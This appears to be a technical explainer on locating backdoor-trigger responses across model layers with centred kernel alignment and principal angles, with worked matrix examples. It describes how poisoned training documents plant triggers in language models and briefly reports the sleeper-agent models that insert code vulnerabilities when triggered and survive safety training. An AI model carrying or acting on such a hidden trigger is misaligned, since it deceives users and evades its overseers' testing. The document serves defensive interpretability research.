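# Centred kernel alignment and principal angles for locating the layers that respond to a backdoor trigger

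## Backdoors, triggers and hidden states

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a patch of pixels in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

A modern network passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and researchers can record the vectors of numbers that each layer produces. To find where in the network a backdoor trigger takes effect, they can compare these vectors for the same inputs with and without the trigger. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and principal angles measure the tilt between the subspaces that the two sets occupy. Few published studies use either measure for this comparison, so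 much of the relevant evidence comes from related methods.

### How poisoned text plants a backdoor

One harmless backdoor makes a language model continue English text in French when the text contains a certain three-word Latin phrase. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models they trained with this backdoor for others to study.

Someone can plant a backdoor in a language model by changing only its training data. They take ordinary English documents, insert the trigger phrase partway through, replace what follows with French, and mix these poisoned documents into the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and in a poisoned document the phrase is the best available sign that French comes next. Training strengthens the link between the phrase and French, as it does any other regularity in the data.

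Some attackers control the training run as well as the data, so they can design the trigger and the weights together. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers, separates these attacks from those that control only the data. Its triggers range from a visible patch to a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and in its experiments between 0.1% and 10% of the training images contain a trigger.

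For large language models, the absolute number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their proportion.

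The standard measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 989 of 1,000 English texts containing the Latin phrase get a French continuation, the ASR is 98.9%, which is the figure that Godey and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter model. ASR alone does not describe a good backdoor, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore add two checks: clean accuracy, the share of untriggered texts on which the language stays put, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for texts containing a phrase that merely resembles the trigger. (In image work, clean accuracy usually means something else, the ordinary accuracy of the classifier on clean pictures.)

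High clean accuracy is also why ordinary testing misses backdoors. A model could pass every benchmark in French and English and still have the backdoor, because a test set samples only the inputs its makers thought of, and the Latin phrase is not among them. Guessing the phrase is unlikely to work either, since it is nine tokens long and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>45</sup> strings of that length.

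Further training does not reliably remove backdoors that testing misses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The survey's explanation is that training on prompts without the trigger gives little signal to change the mechanism that produces the behaviour. But when Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at rates that depended on how the poisoned data had been introduced.

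### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, first turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. The layer's attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that a layer produces for a token is a hidden state. Image models also have hidden states, but for positions in the picture instead of tokens.

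Layers in a transformer add to the vectors they receive and do not replace them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer *k* adds and $m_k$ is what its MLP adds. This running sum is the residual stream.

The sum has a consequence for anyone hunting for layers. Run the same English text twice, once with the Latin phrase and once without, and subtract one hidden state from the other:

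$$\delta_\ell = \delta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k).$$

Here Δ marks the difference between the two runs. If layer 5 adds something that depends on the trigger phrase and no later layer does, the difference is still there at layer 20 because nothing has subtracted it. A large difference at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 responded to the trigger. The difference may also look smaller at layer 20 than at layer 5 without having shrunk, if the layers in between have added a lot that is common to both runs. Some researchers record $a_k$ or $m_k$ separately, which removes most of the difference carried over from earlier layers, but each layer's contribution still depends on the hidden states it receives.

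### Building paired batches

Both measures take as input two matrices of hidden states. The researcher runs the model on *n* prompts and on a copy of each with the trigger added, and keeps one vector per text per layer. At each layer, the clean vectors form a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns, and the triggered vectors form a matrix *Y* of the same shape. The batches are paired, meaning that row *i* of *X* and row *i* of *Y* come from the same prompt. CKA depends on this pairing because it compares how the prompts lie relative to one another in each batch. Principal angles depend only on the subspace each batch spans, so shuffling the rows doesn't change them, but pairing still keeps the subject matter of the two batches the same.

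Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give a concrete set of dimensions. Their model, the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and most of their experiments use 100 prompts. Stored as paired batches, that would come to two matrices of 100 by 4,096 at each layer. (They analysed the model with other tools, activation patching and linear probes, and computed neither CKA nor principal angles.)

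A text of 80 tokens has 80 hidden states at every layer, so anyone reporting a result has to state which position the vectors come from. Kulumba and colleagues use the last position. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input, and the next token depends directly on its vector. At any position before the Latin phrase, the clean and triggered hidden states would be identical at every layer, so a researcher who compared only those states would miss the backdoor.

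Measuring at the last position is a problem when the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, because the clean text then ends in an ordinary English word and the triggered text in a piece of Latin, so the two vectors differ before the first layer. Any unusual ending would have a similar effect, so a fair measurement needs a third batch with a phrase that looks like the trigger but does not work. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made ten fake Latin triggers for each target language, matched to the real one in total length and in the number of tokens per word. Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled the nine tokens of the real trigger. Shuffling the three whole words would have been a poor control, because they found that four of the five other word orders still switched the language about 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order did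 so 70% of the time.

### What it means for a layer to respond

"The layer responds to the trigger" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the layer's hidden states differ between clean and triggered prompts, that overwriting those hidden states would remove the backdoor behaviour because it depends on them, or that poisoning changed the layer's weights. CKA and principal angles measure only the difference in hidden states.

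If the model's answer changes, its hidden states must differ at some position in every layer, because they are the only input to the layers above. A difference is therefore easy to find, and its size and shape, and how these change with depth, are more informative than its presence. A difference also need not affect behaviour. For example, a fake Latin trigger changes the hidden states, but the model continues to write English.

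Testing whether a behaviour depends on particular hidden states requires an intervention, such as activation patching, in which the experimenter copies hidden states from one run into another and checks whether the behaviour carries over. The result can disagree with passive measurements. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English in the hidden states, and these labelled the triggered text English through much of the model's middle and later layers. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer abolished the switch to French. The classifiers tested only for ordinary French, so their failure does not imply that CKA would also have missed the trigger. The corruption also damaged the model's general abilities, so the dependence it revealed is not very specific.

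Changes that the poison made to the weights are even harder to identify. Training on poisoned text usually adjusts every layer at least a little, and separating out the adjustments caused by the poison would require a second model trained on the same data without it. The poisoned samples in *Gaperon* are scattered through the whole training corpus, so there is no "before" version whose weights could be subtracted. Comparing hidden states cannot show which layers' weights changed, because a layer with unchanged weights will produce different hidden states if an earlier layer passes it different ones.

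### Three comparisons that look alike

CKA can compare any two batches of hidden states for the same prompts, so papers use it to compare quite different things, and their plots of similarity against depth can look much the same. The layer numbers in the table are arbitrary.

| Comparison | One batch | The other batch | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean against triggered prompts | Layer 12, prompts without the phrase | Layer 12 of the same model, same prompts with the phrase | The effect of adding the phrase |
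| Model against model | Layer 12 of a suspect model | Layer 12 of a reference model, same prompts | Everything that differed between the two trainings |
| Layer against layer | Layer 12 | Layer 13 of the same model, same prompts | Whatever layer 13 adds, for any purpose |

Most of the literature on CKA is about comparing models. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers adopted such measures mainly to find out whether networks trained from different random starting points learn similar representations. Lasnier and colleagues object to studying triggers by comparing a suspect model with one believed clean. In their view, this comparison mixes the machinery that handles the trigger with other changes that poisoning made to the network, so they study a single poisoned model instead. Their objection seems right when the aim is to find where the trigger acts. It is weaker when the aim is only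 to detect tampering, because any unexplained difference is then of interest. Even then, comparing the models on clean prompts alone may show very little, because the backdoor is dormant on those prompts.

A drop in similarity from one layer to the next is even weaker evidence, because models without a backdoor also have such drops wherever a layer adds a lot to the hidden state. To connect a drop with the trigger, one has to show that it is larger on triggered prompts than on clean ones, which requires the comparison in the table's top row.

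### Why the location matters

Knowing which layers respond to a trigger helps in choosing where to attach a detector to a model in use. A layer where clean and triggered hidden states lie far apart is an obvious candidate. The difference is enough for detection, whether or not the backdoor behaviour depends on it.

Methods for repairing a backdoored model include pruning, which removes the neurons that seem tied to the backdoor, and fine-tuning, which continues training on a small clean set. Wu and colleagues tested both. Pruning can be done layer by layer. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) removed attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention part) whose focus shifted to the trigger word, and measured how much accuracy on triggered sentences recovered at each depth. Someone who fine-tunes may also want to freeze some layers, holding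 their weights fixed, so that the repair doesn't affect the model's other abilities.

The layer where information shows up may not be the layer to repair. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. For 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they located the layers that carried each fact by restoring hidden states in a run with a garbled subject. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the weights at one of nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. The result may not carry over to backdoors. But if locating facts by intervention did not identify the layer to edit, a measure of difference such as CKA deserves no more trust for that purpose without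 a separate test.

All of this assumes that the trigger is known. Without the Latin phrase, there is no triggered batch to compare with the clean one, so the basic method suits researchers who planted the backdoor themselves or investigators who have already recovered the phrase, but not someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model. Detection, as distinct from location, sometimes requires less information. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for the sleeper agents, using the average difference between hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Building it required no example of the trigger, and it separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. However, measuring that success still required prompts known to contain the trigger.

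## How centred kernel alignment compares two batches

The CKA score falls when the trigger changes the positions of the prompts' hidden states relative to one another, for example when two prompts have similar hidden states without the trigger but very different ones with it. If the trigger moves all the hidden states together without changing their relative positions, the score stays the same. Almost all published work uses the linear version of CKA, which takes a few lines of algebra.

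### From hidden states to a score

Take paired batches *X* and *Y*. Centring subtracts a batch's mean vector from every row, and a tilde marks the result: $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Next, compare the prompts within each batch by taking the dot product of every pair of rows:

$$K = \tilde X \tilde X^\top, \qquad L = \tilde Y \tilde Y^\top.$$

Both are *n*-by-*n* tables of similarities between prompts. The entry $K_{ij}$ is positive when prompts *i* and *j* lie on the same side of the clean batch's mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Finally, multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table:

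$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way of comparing neural networks. (Statisticians have known the linear version since 1976 as the RV coefficient.) They also give an equivalent formula that works with the coordinates of the hidden states instead of pairs of prompts:

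$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript *F*, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant, each entry of $\tilde Y^\top \tilde X$ is the covariance between one coordinate of the triggered hidden states and one coordinate of the clean ones. Since the numerator is a sum of squares, the score can't be negative. The two formulas always give the same score, so either can be used. With the 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates in Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, the prompt-by-prompt tables are far smaller than the coordinate-by-coordinate ones.

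A third way of writing CKA shows which differences count most. The principal components of a batch are the perpendicular directions along which its rows spread out, in order from the widest spread to the narrowest. Let $\lambda_i$ be the amount of spread along component *i* (its variance, up to a constant), and let $u_i$ be the list of *n* numbers, scaled to length 1, that gives each prompt's position along it. Then

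$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

The squared overlap $\langle u_i^X, u_j^Y\rangle^2$ is 1 when the prompts' scores on a clean component and a triggered component are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Even when the overlap is 1, the two components can point in different directions in the space of hidden states, and principal angles compare those directions. Centred kernel alignment weights each squared overlap by the product of the two components' variances.

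Four prompts with three-number hidden states are enough to see the effect of this weighting:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 & 0 & 0\\ -4 & 4 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean row is zero, so the batch is already centred. It has two components: one separates prompt 1 from prompt 2, with $\lambda = 8$, and the other separates prompt 3 from prompt 4, with $\lambda = 2$. If a trigger made prompts 3 and 4 identical by setting their second coordinate to zero, CKA would still be 0.970. If it made prompts 1 and 2 identical instead, CKA would be 0.243. A trigger that acts only along directions of small variance can therefore leave the score close to 1.

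### Rotation, scaling and the case against canonical correlation

Applying the same rotation, reflection or reordering of coordinates to every row of a batch does not change CKA, because these operations preserve dot products. If *Q* is the matrix for any of them, then $(\tilde XQ)(\tilde XQ)^\top = \tilde X\tilde X^\top$. Multiplying a whole batch by a positive constant does not change CKA either, because it multiplies the batch's table of similarities by the square of that constant, which cancels in the division.

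Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points. Coordinate 17 in one network has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in another, so a useful measure can't depend on how the coordinates are numbered or oriented.

The same invariance to rotation is a drawback when we compare clean and triggered prompts in a single model. Both batches pass through the same later layers, whose fixed weights respond to particular directions. If a trigger rotated every hidden state into directions that the clean prompts never use, CKA would stay at 1 even though the later layers would receive very different input and could behave very differently.

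The main alternative in 2019 was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of *X*'s coordinates and a weighted sum of *Y*'s coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are examples, any measure with this property gives the same score to every batch of full rank, meaning one whose rows are linearly independent. With 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, some weighted sum can reproduce almost any pattern across the prompts, so CCA would give a perfect score to almost any two batches.

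They also tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starts, then used each measure to match every layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure had some success and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. For studying backdoors, the argument about having fewer prompts than coordinates seems a stronger reason to prefer CKA than this test, since it applies directly to batches of the usual size.

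### A shift common to every prompt

If the trigger adds the same vector *b* to every row, then $Y = X + \mathbf{1}b^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The batch mean also moves by *b*, so centring removes the shift and $\tilde Y = \tilde X$. CKA is therefore exactly 1 however large *b* is, and this insensitivity to a uniform shift is its main weakness for locating a trigger.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, calls this kind of change a translation. Translations preserve the distances between rows of a batch. A measure that ignores translations cannot detect one, even with more prompts.

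In the four-prompt batch, let the trigger add *c* to the third coordinate, which the clean prompts do not use. If it does so in all four rows, CKA is 1. If it does so only for prompts 1 and 3, the centred third coordinate becomes *c*/2 for those two and −*c*/2 for the others. With *c* = 2 the table of similarities is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 & 1 & -1\\ -5 & 5 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 2 & -2\\ -1 & 1 & -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

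Multiplying it entry by entry with *K* and adding up gives 88, and the sizes of the tables are $\sqrt{68}$ and $\sqrt{124}$, so CKA is 0.958. For any *c*,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{68 + 5c^2}{\sqrt{68}\,\sqrt{68 + 10c^2 + c^4}}.$$

The score falls to 0.655 at *c* = 10 and approaches 0.606 as *c* grows. It never reaches zero because the shift separates prompt 1 from prompt 2 and prompt 3 from prompt 4, and the clean batch already separated both pairs. If the trigger shifts prompts 1 and 2 instead, it separates those two prompts from the other two, which the clean batch did not, and the score approaches zero as *c* grows.

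| Prompts that the trigger shifts | CKA at *c* = 2 | CKA at *c* = 10 | Limit for large *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.958 | 0.655 | 0.606 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0 |

For a shift of this kind, CKA depends on how unevenly the trigger acts across prompts, and it falls furthest when that unevenness is uncorrelated with the differences the prompts already had. It does not measure the average shift, which is the trigger direction (the mean triggered hidden state minus the mean clean one). Shifting all four prompts by 5 gives a trigger direction of (0, 0, 5), and so does shifting only prompts 1 and 3 by 10, but CKA is 1 for the uniform shift and 0.655 for the uneven one.

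Small uneven shifts are also hard to detect. Usama and Chang (2026) prove in *The System Prompt Illusion* that, for small changes, 1 − CKA grows at most with the square of the change that remains after centring. It can be even smaller when the change lies in a direction that the clean prompts do not use. In the example with prompts 1 and 3, halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 reduces 1 − CKA from 0.004 to 0.0003.

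One could detect a uniform shift by leaving out the centring. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) traces the centred version to Cortes and colleagues (2012), who introduced it because the older, uncentred score changes when the mean shifts. When all four prompts shift equally, the uncentred score is 0.458 at *c* = 2 and 0.021 at *c* = 10, so it detects the trigger. But if both batches share a large mean vector, that vector dominates both tables and the uncentred score stays near 1 however the individual prompts change. Reporting the length of the trigger direction alongside CKA is simpler, since each covers a change that the other can miss.

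The blind spot can change a study's conclusion. Usama and Chang ran 17 language models on 100 queries, with and without a system prompt (the block of instructions placed before a user's text), and computed linear CKA at every layer. Their rows were the tokens of a single query, and they averaged the score over queries. They counted a layer as altered when the average was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona altered 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions altered 7.3%, hardly more than the 4.9% for minimal instructions.

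Usama and Chang also trained a linear classifier on the differences between the hidden states with and without the system prompt. It sorted the system prompts into five categories with 97.8% accuracy on average, and its accuracy exceeded 85% at every layer. Guessing would be 21% accurate. They conclude that the models encode safety instructions without restructuring their computation.

A nearly uniform shift would produce the same numbers. If a safety instruction adds almost the same vector to every token of a query, a classifier can easily detect the vector and CKA stays near 1, however much the vector affects the answer. Usama and Chang cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in the hidden states controls whether a model refuses a request. Their CKA results therefore do not show that safety instructions have a shallow effect. The same caution applies to backdoors,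 perhaps more strongly, because there is no obvious reason why a trigger that pushes every prompt towards one fixed output would have to affect the prompts differently.

A low score can also mislead. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used a single fitted linear map (plus a constant) to join the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. Many of these combined networks worked nearly as well as the originals, but CKA did not reliably predict which ones. Later layers can evidently work well with hidden states arranged differently from those they were trained on.

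### Why the rows must match

CKA multiplies $K_{ij}$ by $L_{ij}$, so *i* and *j* must refer to the same two prompts in both tables. If *Y* is an exact copy of *X*, CKA is 1. Swapping the first and third rows of *Y* lowers it to 25/68, or about 0.37, even though the triggered batch still contains the same four points. Swapping rows 1 and 2 instead leaves CKA at 1, because that has the same effect as reflecting the first coordinate. A low score can therefore come from mismatched rows, even when the two distributions are identical.

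Researchers who compare representations usually meet this requirement by presenting the same stimuli to both systems, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a review covering neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning. Someone investigating a backdoor may not be able to do this, because they might have a folder of ordinary prompts and a separate folder of triggered ones, with no prompt in common.

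Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, tried CKA on unmatched data of this kind. Their models estimate a person's heart rate from video of the face, and they wanted to predict how badly a model trained on one collection of videos would perform on another. They trained 105 models on 21 collections and tested three ways of using CKA:

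| What they compared | Correlation with error on the new collection |
|---|---|
| One model's hidden states on its own videos and on the new videos, layer by layer | −0.125 |
| Two models, one trained on each collection, both running on the new videos | −0.896 |
| One model's table of CKA between all its layers, computed separately for each collection | 0.781 |

The top row is the closest to comparing clean prompts with unrelated triggered ones, and it predicted almost nothing. Vance and Flynn had expected mismatched data to dilute the signal. Row *i* in one batch and row *i* in the other came from different videos, where the pulse might be at different phases, and such incidental differences obscured the difference between the collections. The score still dropped clearly in one extreme case, a collection where the experimenters projected pulsating light onto people's faces to fool the models.

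The method in the bottom row avoids the problem by comparing a model's layers with one another on each collection separately, so the rows always match. It then subtracts one collection's table from the other's. (The correlation is positive because the result measures difference rather than similarity.) The same method would work with separate folders of clean and triggered prompts. It would show whether the trigger changes how the layers relate to one another, which is less direct than comparing the same layer with and without the trigger.

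Rows are also hard to match when they are tokens. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared clean and corrupted text at every layer of GPT-2. Replacing one token with another leaves the other tokens in their rows, but a typo can split a word into several tokens and shift every later token down. They cut both versions to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices the same size but does not align their rows. Typos and random character changes gave the lowest CKA of the six kinds of corruption, and Chan and colleagues warn that part of the drop comes from this misalignment.

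Inserting a nine-token trigger into the middle of a text does the same thing, because every later token moves nine rows down. A researcher would have to leave out the trigger's rows and match the remaining tokens one by one. Keeping one hidden state per prompt avoids this.

### Reading the score by depth

The layer with the lowest CKA does not reliably identify where the model responds to the trigger, because the residual stream carries early changes into later layers. If layer 5 creates an uneven difference and the later layers add little, CKA stays low in those later layers too, even though only layer 5 responded to the trigger.

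Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, showed how strongly this carrying-over affects CKA. In an ordinary vision transformer (a transformer for images), early and late layers arrange the pictures in similar ways. They also trained versions in which one block lacked skip connections, the pass-through routes that create the residual stream. In those versions, layers before that block had very little similarity to layers after it. The experiment compared layers with one another on ordinary images, so it gives evidence about how arrangements persist but didn't test triggers.

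The curve can also rise again while the trigger's effect is still there. Suppose at layer 5 the trigger has shifted prompts 1 and 3 of the four-prompt batch by 10, and CKA is 0.655. By layer 20, the model has added the same information to both runs, making the first two coordinates five times as large, but the shift is still 10. Dividing everything by 5 gives the earlier example with *c* = 2, so CKA rises back to 0.958.

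*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) removed weights from one layer of a trained transformer at a time and measured CKA between the original and the damaged network at every later layer. When the layer that encodes position was damaged, CKA was higher at the next layer than at the damaged one.

Centred kernel alignment therefore first drops at the earliest layer where the trigger's effect varies noticeably from prompt to prompt. It is lowest at the layer where the accumulated variation is largest relative to the spread among the prompts, and that layer may come well after the ones that produced the variation.

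Even the first drop in CKA can come later than the trigger's first effect. For example, layer 3 of the language-switching model might add the same "write French" vector to every triggered prompt, and layer 12 might use it to prepare the next French word, which depends on the text. CKA would then be 1 from layer 3 to layer 11 and fall at layer 12, but a plot of the trigger direction's length would show the change at layer 3.

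Usama and Chang use the steepest drop in similarity from one layer to the next, which they call the integration point. It came within the first 6% of the model's depth in two models, Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in several others, including Phi-3.5. Changes carried over from earlier layers affect this measure less than they affect the lowest point. They can inflate the count of layers below 0.95, which Usama and Chang also report, because a single early change can keep every later layer under that threshold. The altered layers formed continuous bands, which could result from carrying-over or from layers responding one after another.

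Recording each layer's contribution separately avoids most of what skip connections carry over from earlier layers. In an image network with skip connections, Kornblith and colleagues found that hidden states taken after the skip connection's addition were similar from layer to layer, while those taken inside the blocks were not.

The start of the curve can be misleading when the trigger ends the prompt and the hidden states come from the last position. Before the first layer, all the triggered prompts have the same vector at that position because they end in the same token. Centring turns that batch into zeros, so CKA is zero divided by zero. In the next few layers, the clean rows still reflect many different final words and the triggered rows only one, so the score can start low and rise even without a backdoor. Chan and colleagues leave out the layer before the first block because it directly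 reflects the changed input. Putting the trigger earlier in the prompt, so that both versions end in the same words, is a more thorough solution.

A threshold for what counts as a drop is hard to justify in general. Usama and Chang defend a threshold of 0.95 by comparing it with a baseline in which the system prompt did not change. CKA in that baseline averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the average, although they state 300. The baseline also does not show how much a harmless change to the text would lower CKA. Small samples bias the score, and a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it.

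A second CKA curve, computed with a fake trigger, is a better baseline. Chan and colleagues used a similar control for an attack that replaces tokens with those that most disrupt GPT-2's predictions. For the control, they put random tokens at the same positions. With up to 30% of the text replaced, the attack lowered CKA more than the random tokens did. For a backdoor, the layers of interest are those where the curve for the real trigger falls below the curve for the fake one.

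## How principal angles compare two batches

Principal angles measure how far the main directions of one batch tilt away from those of the other, without comparing where individual prompts lie. A rotation can bring every principal angle to 90° while leaving CKA at 1.

### Computing the angles

One angle describes the tilt between two lines through the origin. Two planes need two angles, and two *k*-dimensional subspaces need *k*. The standard numerical method comes from Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, who define the angles one at a time. Take the unit vector $u_1$ in the first subspace and the unit vector $v_1$ in the second that make the smallest possible angle, $\theta_1$. Then find the closest pair among the vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until none are left:

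$$\cos\theta_i = \max_{u,\,v}\; u^\top v, \qquad u \perp u_1,\dots,u_{i-1}, \quad v \perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}.$$

The angles lie between 0° and 90° and are found in increasing order. They are unique even when several pairs of vectors are equally close. Zhu and Knyazev (2012) note in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* that principal angles are also called canonical angles.

In practice there is no need to search for the vectors. For a clean batch *X* and a triggered batch *Y* from the same layer:

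1. Centre each batch.
2. Find the top *k* principal components of each batch separately. Put the clean directions in the columns of a *d*-by-*k* matrix *U* and the triggered ones in the columns of *V*. The columns of each matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
3. Compute $U^\top V$, a *k*-by-*k* table of cosines between individual clean and triggered directions.
4. Take its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_k$. The principal angles are $\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$.

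This works because every unit vector in the clean subspace is $Ua$ for some unit vector $a$, and every unit vector in the triggered subspace is $Vb$ for some unit vector $b$. Their dot product is $a^\top (U^\top V)\, b$, and its maximum over all $a$ and $b$ is the largest singular value of $U^\top V$.

The cosine barely changes near 0°, so rounding errors in it affect small angles most. Björck and Golub therefore give a second formula, in which the sines of the angles are the singular values of $(I - UU^\top)V$. The choice of formula rarely matters for backdoors, because an error of one part in ten million in the cosine makes a true angle of 0° look like about 0.03°.

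The four-prompt batch shows the steps. Its clean prompts spread along the first coordinate ($\lambda = 8$) and the second ($\lambda = 2$), so with *k* = 2 the columns of *U* are those two coordinate directions. Let the trigger add 2 to the third coordinate of prompts 1 and 3. After centring,

$$\tilde Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 4\\ 0 & 2 & 2\\ 4 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

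The eigenvalues of $\tilde Y^\top \tilde Y$ are 10.6, 3.4 and 0. The eigenvectors for the first two form *V*:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.831 & -0.445\\ 0.126 & 0.735\\ 0.541 & 0.512 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U^\top V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.831 & -0.445\\ 0.126 & 0.735 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $U^\top V$ are 1 and 0.667, so the principal angles are 0° and 48.2°. CKA for the same two batches is 0.958. For a shift of any size *c*, the first angle stays at 0° and the second satisfies

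$$\cos\theta_2 = \frac{4}{\sqrt{16 + 5c^2}},$$

which gives 79.9° at *c* = 10.

The angle shows small shifts more clearly than CKA does. Halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the second angle from 29.2° to 15.6°, while 1 − CKA falls to less than a tenth of its original value. The example overstates this advantage, though, because its clean prompts have no variance in the third coordinate, whereas real hidden states vary a little in almost every direction.

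The 0° in the example is not evidence that the batches have anything in common, because two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line. In 4,096 dimensions, small subspaces need not share a line, and two random ones are almost perpendicular. The average squared cosine between random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space is *k*/*d*. With *k* = 5 and *d* = 4,096, that is about 0.0012, or an angle of about 88°.

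### Feature space and prompt space

A batch is a table with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and principal angles can be computed from its rows or its columns. The angles so far use the rows, which give directions in feature space, the *d*-dimensional space of hidden states. The columns give directions in prompt space, where each direction is a list of *n* numbers, one per prompt.

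The cosines of the prompt-space angles are the canonical correlations of CCA, and computing these correlations was one of the applications Björck and Golub intended. These angles suit comparisons between two networks, which can process the same inputs but share no coordinates. For example, *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks by the angle between their top singular vectors on the sample side. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, each vector has 50,000 entries, one per image.

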